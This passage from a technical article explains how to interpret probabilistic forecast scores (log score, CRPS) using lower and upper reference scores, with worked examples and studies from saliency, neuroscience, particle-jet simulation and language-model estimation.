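Choosing the best-scoring of many models on a small test set is the same kind of contest, even though the models' overconfidence isn't deliberate. The more overconfident models there are, the more likely it is that one of them comes first because the test set happens to contain no outcomes to which it gave very low probability. Sivula and colleagues advise against using cross-validation directly to choose among many models, because selection is likely to bias the winner's score upwards. For a handful of models, they suggest comparing each with the best one, and averaging the models' predictions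 if there is no clear winner.

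## Lower and upper reference scores

A mean log score of −1.5 nats could be excellent or terrible, because the log score depends on the units of the outcome and has no natural zero or limits. The best possible CRPS is zero, but a forecaster can reach it only by putting all the probability on the exact value that occurs. A CRPS of 0.6 °C could therefore be far from the best achievable score or already equal to it, depending on how predictable the weather is.

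Such scores are easier to interpret alongside two reference scores. The lower reference is the score of a predictor that ignores the inputs and always predicts the same distribution, usually the overall distribution of outcomes. The upper reference is the best score that seems attainable given the noise in the outcomes. Many researchers call them bounds, or a floor and a ceiling. "Lower" means lower quality, so for the CRPS, where smaller values are better, the lower reference is the larger number.

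### The four forecasters on a common scale

In the four-forecaster example, both references are known exactly. Someone who doesn't know k can do no better than state the overall distribution, a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4. This has an expected log score of −2.112 nats and an expected CRPS of 1.128. A knows k and the distribution of the noise, so A's expected scores of −1.419 and 0.564 are the upper references. Any other score can then be placed between the two:

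rescaled score = (model's score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference).

A rescaled score of 0 means the model does only as well as a prediction that ignores the inputs, and 1 means it matches the upper reference. The formula works for both scoring rules because the numerator and denominator both change sign when lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Rescaled log score | Rescaled CRPS |
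|---|---|---|
| Ignores k | 0 | 0 |
| A (correct) | 1 | 1 |
| B (biased) | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| C (overconfident) | −0.16 | 0.92 |
| D (underconfident) | 0.54 | 0.84 |

C has a worse log score than a forecaster who knows nothing about k, but the best CRPS of the three faulty forecasters. Knowing k improves the log score by 0.693 nats (the distance between the references), while C's overconfidence worsens it by 0.807. Knowing k improves the CRPS by 0.564, and the overconfidence worsens it by only 0.046.

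Both figures are right, and which one matters depends on the use. C always predicts the correct mean, so someone who needs to know roughly where the outcome will fall should prefer it to a forecaster who ignores k. Someone who sets insurance premiums should not, because C assigns a probability of 1 in 16,000 to noise larger than 2 in absolute value, which occurs in about 1 in 22 outcomes.

For the log score, the difference between the upper and lower reference scores is the mutual information between the inputs and the outcome, which measures how much knowing the inputs can improve the predictions. Here it is 0.693 nats, or exactly one bit (the unit for base-2 logarithms).

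Meteorologists often use a simpler skill score for the CRPS, 1 minus the ratio of the model's score to the lower reference. Perfect foresight then has a skill of 1, which Gneiting and Raftery describe as the usual choice for the top of the scale. On this scale A's skill is 0.50 instead of 1, because half of the lower reference's CRPS comes from noise that nobody can predict. Readers therefore need to know what a skill of 1 represents before they can call 0.50 mediocre.

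### What the lower reference should know

A predictor that ignores the inputs may still contain a good deal of information about the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of forecasting the maximum temperature in Seattle on 4 July, for which the usual reference is a smoothed record of past temperatures on that date. A reference built from every day of the year would be much easier to beat.

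Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge (2014), in *How close are we to understanding image-based saliency?*, show how much this choice can matter. They used 463 photographs to test models that predict where people look. They measured log scores in bits per fixation (a point where the gaze rests), relative to a uniform distribution over the image. The best model scored 1.29 bits. The upper reference, which predicted each person's fixations from those of other people viewing the same image, scored 2.1 bits. By that comparison, the best model captured 62% of the predictable information.

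People tend to look at the centre of any picture. A predictor based only on where people had looked in *other* images scored 0.89 bits. When Kümmerer and colleagues used it as the lower reference, the best model achieved only 34% of the possible gain. Many of the models scored below this reference until the team added a bias towards the centre. These results contradicted some researchers' view that such models were approaching the limits set by differences between people. On the same kind of scale, *Deep Gaze I* (2014) later reached 56% and *DeepGaze II* (2016) reached 87%.

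Neuroscientists use similar scales for models that predict how often a nerve cell fires. A score that uses both a lower and an upper reference is often called normalised information gain. *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale* (2025) uses only a lower reference, which is a constant prediction at the cell's mean firing rate. It subtracts the log-likelihood of this prediction from the model's, then divides by the number of spikes so that active and quiet cells are comparable. The result is measured in "bits per spike". A score above zero means the model predicts better than the mean rate does, but without an upper reference we can't tell how much the model could still improve.

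### Finding the upper reference

The lower reference score requires only a list of outcomes. The upper reference score is harder to determine because it depends on how much of the variation in the outcomes is unpredictable.

#### Known noise

Sometimes the noise is known, as in a simulation or when a laboratory has tested its instrument thoroughly. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the upper reference is −1.419 − ln σ for the log score and 0.564σ for the CRPS. An error in σ changes every rescaled score. If an analyst believed that the noise in the example had a standard deviation of 0.8 instead of 1, B's rescaled log score would fall from 0.82 to 0.62 for the same predictions. The instrument's noise may also be only part of the unpredictable variation, in which case no model can reach the reference.

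#### Repeated measurements

If the same conditions occur several times, the variation among the repeats shows how unpredictable the outcome is. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) uses recordings from a monkey that viewed 22,248 photographs. The data include each recording channel's reliability, which measures how reproducible its average response was across repeats. For the 50 most reliable channels in each of two brain areas, reliability averaged 0.92 in one area and 0.90 in the other, which the paper treats as a ceiling for any model. These values are correlations and concern only average responses, so they can't serve as upper references for whole distributions.

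To get a reference score for predictions of a whole distribution, the analyst can predict each repeat from the others. With few repeats, this makes the reference too pessimistic. Suppose there are five repeats with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation 1. The mean of the other four has a variance of ¼, so the best prediction from them alone has a variance of 1.25. It scores 0.11 nats below the true distribution on average, and its expected CRPS is 0.631 instead of 0.564. A model that has learned from many other conditions could easily beat these scores. Including the repeat itself in the data used to predict it makes the reference too optimistic. A Gaussian centred on the mean of all five repeats, with standard deviation 1, scores 0.10 nats above the true distribution on average.

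If the noise level is also unknown, a Bayesian predictive distribution can average over the plausible means and noise levels. This avoids the worst overconfidence but can't add information that the repeats don't contain.

#### An oracle model

An oracle is a model that receives information no real model would have. *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* studies a device that lets people type by detecting their brain responses to flashing letters, with a language model helping to guess the next letter. To find an upper bound on typing speed, the study replaced the language model with an oracle that removed all uncertainty about the text, and left the rest of the system unchanged. No language model could exceed this bound within that system, but a better method of reading the brain signals could. The study therefore calls its bounds practical limits for this design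 rather than limits on what the brain signals could convey.

#### A distribution fitted in hindsight

*BrainWideBench* (2026) compares models of neural activity with a "saturated" model, which sets each predicted rate equal to the observed spike count. A rescaled score of 1 means matching the saturated model, 0 means matching a constant rate, and negative values mean doing worse than the constant rate.

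An upper reference score computed from the observed outcomes is higher than real predictions can reach. Suppose a cell's expected number of spikes per interval is 1 in half of the intervals and 3 in the other half, and the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Over many intervals, a model that always predicted the correct expected number would get a rescaled score of only about 0.32, so a score of 0.3 could be close to the best achievable. For continuous outcomes, this approach fails under the log score unless the analyst fixes the predicted spread, because the density at the observed value grows without limit as the distribution narrows around it.

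#### Similar cases in the training data

When there are no exact repeats of the conditions, training cases with similar inputs can be used instead. Other estimates from training data are also possible. *Physics-informed random neural architectures on compact boundaryless multiply connected manifolds* (2026) divides a model's CRPS by a benchmark estimated from the training set. A ratio of 1.2 means the model's CRPS is 20% higher than the benchmark. According to the paper, this 20% should not be read as a percentage error in the physical quantities.

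### A floor and a ceiling for simulated particle jets

*Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (Dumbre and Dube, 2026) estimates both references for a problem in particle physics. When protons collide, the quarks and gluons inside them (partons) produce sprays of particles called jets, which detectors record. Simulating this in detail is slow, so physicists train models to predict a jet's properties directly from its parton. Dumbre and Dube used about 10.8 million simulated parton–jet pairs from the CMS experiment at CERN. They trained a mixture density network, which outputs a mixture of eight Gaussians, and a flow-matching model, which gradually turns random noise into predicted jets. Both models predicted four quantities per jet.

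Physicists often compare the overall distribution of predicted jets with that of real jets, but this check is inadequate. A sampler that ignores the parton and draws a random jet from the training data reproduces the overall distribution by design, yet it is useless for predicting any particular jet. On this check, it beat the mixture network for all four quantities under two measures of distance, with errors 3.65 to 22.4 times smaller. The flow-matching model did better than the mixture network, but the sampler still beat it on two of the four quantities.

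#### The floor

The CRPS scores each jet separately, so it detects this failure. Dumbre and Dube used the sampler's score as the lower reference and calculated it exactly, by scoring the distribution of all N test outcomes against each of them. With the outcomes sorted from smallest to largest, this comes to

floor = (1/N²) × Σ (2i − N − 1) y₍ᵢ₎,

where y₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest outcome. If the outcomes are 1, 2 and 6, the weights are −2, 0 and 2, and the floor is (−2 + 12)/9 = 1.11. This is half the average distance between two outcomes, with all N² ordered pairs counted. Meteorologists already knew the quantity as the "uncertainty" part of the CRPS, from a decomposition that Hans Hersbach published in 2000.

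They warn against estimating the floor from random draws while scoring the models with the fair estimator. With 50 draws, the plain estimate makes the floor 2% too high. This can add as much as two percentage points of apparent skill, more than some of the real skill in this problem.

#### The ceiling

The upper reference comes from nearest neighbours. For each test jet, the method finds the k training jets with the most similar partons of the same type, and uses their true outcomes as the prediction. It computes the fair CRPS for k = 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It then fits a straight line to the mean CRPS against the average distance to the furthest neighbour used, and takes the line's value at distance zero, where the neighbours would have exactly the same inputs as the test jet.

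At any fixed k, the neighbours' inputs differ slightly from those of the test jet, so their outcomes come from a slightly blurred version of the true distribution. Because the CRPS is proper, the blurred version can't have a better expected score than the true one, so the score at each k is a cautious estimate of the best attainable score. The value extrapolated to distance zero may be too high or too low, because the straight line may lie above or below the true curve.

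A programming mistake that leaves test jets in the reference data would badly distort the ceiling. Each of those jets would be its own nearest neighbour, so one of its draws would be a perfect prediction. With five neighbours, this lowered the CRPS by 40%.

The table shows the ceiling as a skill score (1 minus the ratio of its CRPS to the floor's) and the results of two further checks.

| Predicted quantity | Skill of the ceiling | Skill of the ceiling within momentum groups | Share of the flow model's skill that a lookup table achieved |
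|---|---|---|---|
| Jet momentum relative to the parton's | 3.5% | 2.3% | 91% |
| Jet mass relative to its momentum | 28.7% | 10.1% | 99% |
| Change of angle to the beam | 2.2% | 1.5% | 61% |
| Change of angle around the beam | 1.3% | 0.4% | 85% |

A skill of 1.3% or 3.5% would look like failure without the ceiling for comparison. Both models came within half a percentage point of the ceiling on every quantity, which suggests that they had extracted nearly all the information in the inputs. The lookup table's results support this interpretation. The table grouped the training jets into 17,280 cells by their inputs and predicted by drawing from the matching cell. Without any training, it achieved most of the flow model's skill on three of the four quantities.

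The evidence is weakest for the two angles. Half a percentage point is more than a third of the 1.3% available for the last quantity, so a model could be within that margin and still miss a good part of what it could have learned. Dumbre and Dube acknowledge this and say the ceiling does not prove that the models can't improve. The scores are also computed separately for each quantity, so they can't show whether the models predict the right correlations between quantities.

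#### Skill depends on the spread of the test set

Atmospheric scientists introduced skill scores partly to compare forecasts for places and seasons that differ in predictability. But a skill score also depends on how varied the test set is. Hersbach gave the example of a sample that combined temperatures from Norway in January and Spain in March. The overall distribution of these temperatures is very wide, so a forecaster who knows only which country a forecast is for can easily beat it.

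If k had a variance of 15 instead of 3, and the noise and the forecasters' errors stayed the same, the distance between the log-score references would double to 1.386 nats. B's rescaled log score would rise from 0.82 to 0.91, and C's from −0.16 to 0.42. If k had a variance of only 0.1, the references would be 0.048 nats apart, and B's rescaled log score would fall to −1.6.

To reduce this dependence, Dumbre and Dube divided the test jets into 14 groups by the parton's momentum and recomputed the floor within each group. For jet mass, the skill of the ceiling fell from 28.7% to 10.1%, since much of the original skill had come from knowing the momentum. The result depended heavily on the grouping variable but little on the number of groups. Grouping by the parton's angle to the beam left the skill at 27.9%, while grouping by momentum and parton type together reduced it to about 3%. Each figure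 measures what the inputs add to a different starting point, so none is the single correct one, and a skill score within groups means little unless the researchers say how they formed the groups.

#### A flat CRPS can hide overfitting

Dumbre and Dube also kept training the mixture network after its log score on validation data had peaked. Over the next 62 passes through the training data, the log score fell by 0.046 nats, or 1.53%, while the CRPS worsened by only 0.18%. Anyone monitoring only the CRPS would probably have missed the overfitting.

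As they point out, the two percentages aren't comparable. A percentage of a log score has no clear meaning without a natural zero, and here the log score covered all four quantities jointly while the CRPS was an average of four separate scores. A better comparison is with another of their experiments, where adding the parton type as an input improved the log score by 0.106 nats. Overtraining worsened the log score by a little over 40% of that amount, which is a substantial loss.

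### Language models measured in samples

A reference can also be something people understand from experience, such as the value of a small sample. In *OpenEstimate*, language models give distributions over 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The questions come from Glassdoor job adverts, the Pitchbook database of company finances and NHANES, a US health survey.

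The baseline is a Bayesian prediction that starts from a very weak prior and updates on five random records from the relevant group. The benchmark averages the baseline's CRPS over many possible samples of five records, then divides the language model's CRPS by that average. A ratio below 1 means the language model scored better than the baseline did on average.

| Model | Company finances | Health survey | Job adverts |
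|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.74 | 19.17 | 10.56 |

(These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the ratios don't describe current ones. The smallest model often got the units wrong.)

The ratios convert roughly into numbers of records. The uncertainty of a mean shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the expected CRPS of a correct Gaussian is proportional to its standard deviation, so the CRPS from one record should be about √5, or 2.24, times the CRPS from five. By this estimate, o4-mini's distributions for job adverts were slightly less informative than a single advert, while those for company finances were about as informative as five records.

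*OpenEstimate* also counts how often o4-mini's mean was closer to the truth than the mean of the baseline, which used samples of 5, 10, 20 or 30 records. On the health survey, o4-mini was closer 74% of the time against five records and 38% against thirty. On job adverts, its win rate fell from 37% to 9%, and on company finances it stayed near 50%. The win rate and the CRPS ratio can disagree. Against five records on the health survey, o4-mini's mean was usually closer, but its CRPS was 17% worse on average. A few large misses or too much confidence could explain this.

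A distribution that predicts worse than a few records may still improve predictions when combined with them. When the researchers combined o4-mini's distribution with five records, the result beat the same five records with an uninformative prior about 70% of the time in all three areas. With thirty records, that rate fell to 50% on the health survey, which is no advantage, but rose to 82% on company finances.

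This baseline is neither a lower nor an upper reference in the earlier sense. It uses data that the language model doesn't have, so a ratio above 1 does not show that the model has no relevant information. The baseline's records also come from the same dataset as the true answer, which gives large samples an advantage when the group is small. Because the ratio averages CRPS over all the statistics in an area before dividing, statistics with large values can dominate it, the problem that Bolin and Wallin described.

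### References from five, ten or thirty outcomes

Dumbre and Dube scored 200,000 test jets per run. With ten test outcomes, the references themselves become unreliable.

Suppose an analyst fits a Gaussian to the test outcomes and uses its score on them as the lower reference. Because its parameters were fitted to those outcomes, the Gaussian scores better on them than the true distribution does. Using the sample mean instead of the true mean reduces the average squared standardised error by 1/n, which raises the log score by 1/(2n). Fitting the standard deviation adds roughly another 1/(2n), for a total gain of about 1/n nats per outcome.

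The CRPS floor has a similar bias. It includes each outcome's zero distance from itself, so on average it is (n − 1)/n times its true value.

| Test outcomes | Average log-score advantage of the fitted Gaussian (nats) | Average shortfall of the CRPS floor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3% |

Both biases make the lower reference look better than it should, which makes the models look worse. With the average bias for ten outcomes, D's rescaled log score would drop from 0.54 to 0.45 and its rescaled CRPS from 0.84 to 0.80. An *upper* reference fitted to the test outcomes also looks better than it should. If the analyst knew k and fitted a Gaussian to the ten prediction errors, the upper reference would be about 0.11 nats too high, almost as much as B's bias lowers its score.

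For the CRPS, the bias disappears if the analyst divides by n(n − 1) instead of n², which amounts to predicting each outcome from the others. Dumbre and Dube made this correction when they compared different groupings, some of which were small. The analyst can instead fit the lower reference to the training outcomes, but with little training data this errs the other way and makes the reference too easy to beat. A Gaussian fitted to ten training outcomes scores about 0.18 nats below the true overall distribution on new data.

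Reference scores estimated from a small test set are still noisy after the bias is removed. With ten outcomes in the four-forecaster example, the corrected CRPS floor has a standard error of 0.27 around its true value of 1.128, and the distance between the two log-score references has a standard error of 0.27 nats, which is 40% of the true distance.

#### Beating the upper reference

On the quiet set of ten outcomes described earlier, A's mean log score was −1.14 and C's was −1.12. Rescaled using the expected references, these scores become 1.40 and 1.43. Both exceed 1 because the noise happened to be small, so every prediction near k scored well. A's mean score exceeds the upper reference of −1.419 on 56% of test sets of ten, and even B's does so on 37%.

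Scoring the references on the same outcomes as the model removes some of this luck. B then beats the upper reference only when it beats A, which happens 21% of the time. If the upper reference is itself an estimate, a good model can score better or worse than it even with a lot of data. Dumbre and Dube repeatedly redrew their reference data and compared a model with the upper reference 312 times. The models beat it in 54% of the comparisons, always by a tiny margin.

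The references describe how predictable the outcomes are, not how precisely the test set measures a model. They are easy to mistake for confidence limits, especially when a chart labels them "lower bound" and "upper bound". With ten outcomes, A's standard error of 0.22 nats becomes 0.32 on the rescaled log-score axis, even if both references are known exactly. A chart that shows a model at 0.8 therefore needs an error bar as well as the two reference lines.

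### When a skill score rewards dishonesty

Subtracting a reference from a model's score is harmless, because the model's prediction does not affect the amount subtracted. Dividing by a reference that depends on the outcomes is riskier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that ratio skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper.

For example, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain on a single day is 70%, and the reference forecast is always 30%. Under Brier's penalty, the reference's penalty is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry. The skill score is 1 minus the forecaster's penalty divided by the reference's, so the same error lowers the score more than five times as much on a dry day as on a wet one. An honest forecast of 70% has an expected skill of −0.76. The forecaster gets the highest expected skill by matching the reference's 30%, which guarantees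 a skill of 0.

The incentive to give a dishonest forecast shrinks as the test set grows. If the score is a single ratio of totals over ten such days, the best forecast is about 67%. Over many days, the reference's average penalty hardly varies, so an honest forecast is almost optimal. Allan Murphy showed this in 1973 for this kind of skill score. Gneiting and Raftery reject a later claim that the score is exactly proper.

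For a small test set, the simplest solution is to choose between models by their original mean scores and use the rescaled scores only to describe the results. Alternatively, the analyst can fix both references as constants before seeing the test outcomes. The rescaled score then differs from the original only in its zero and unit, so it stays proper.
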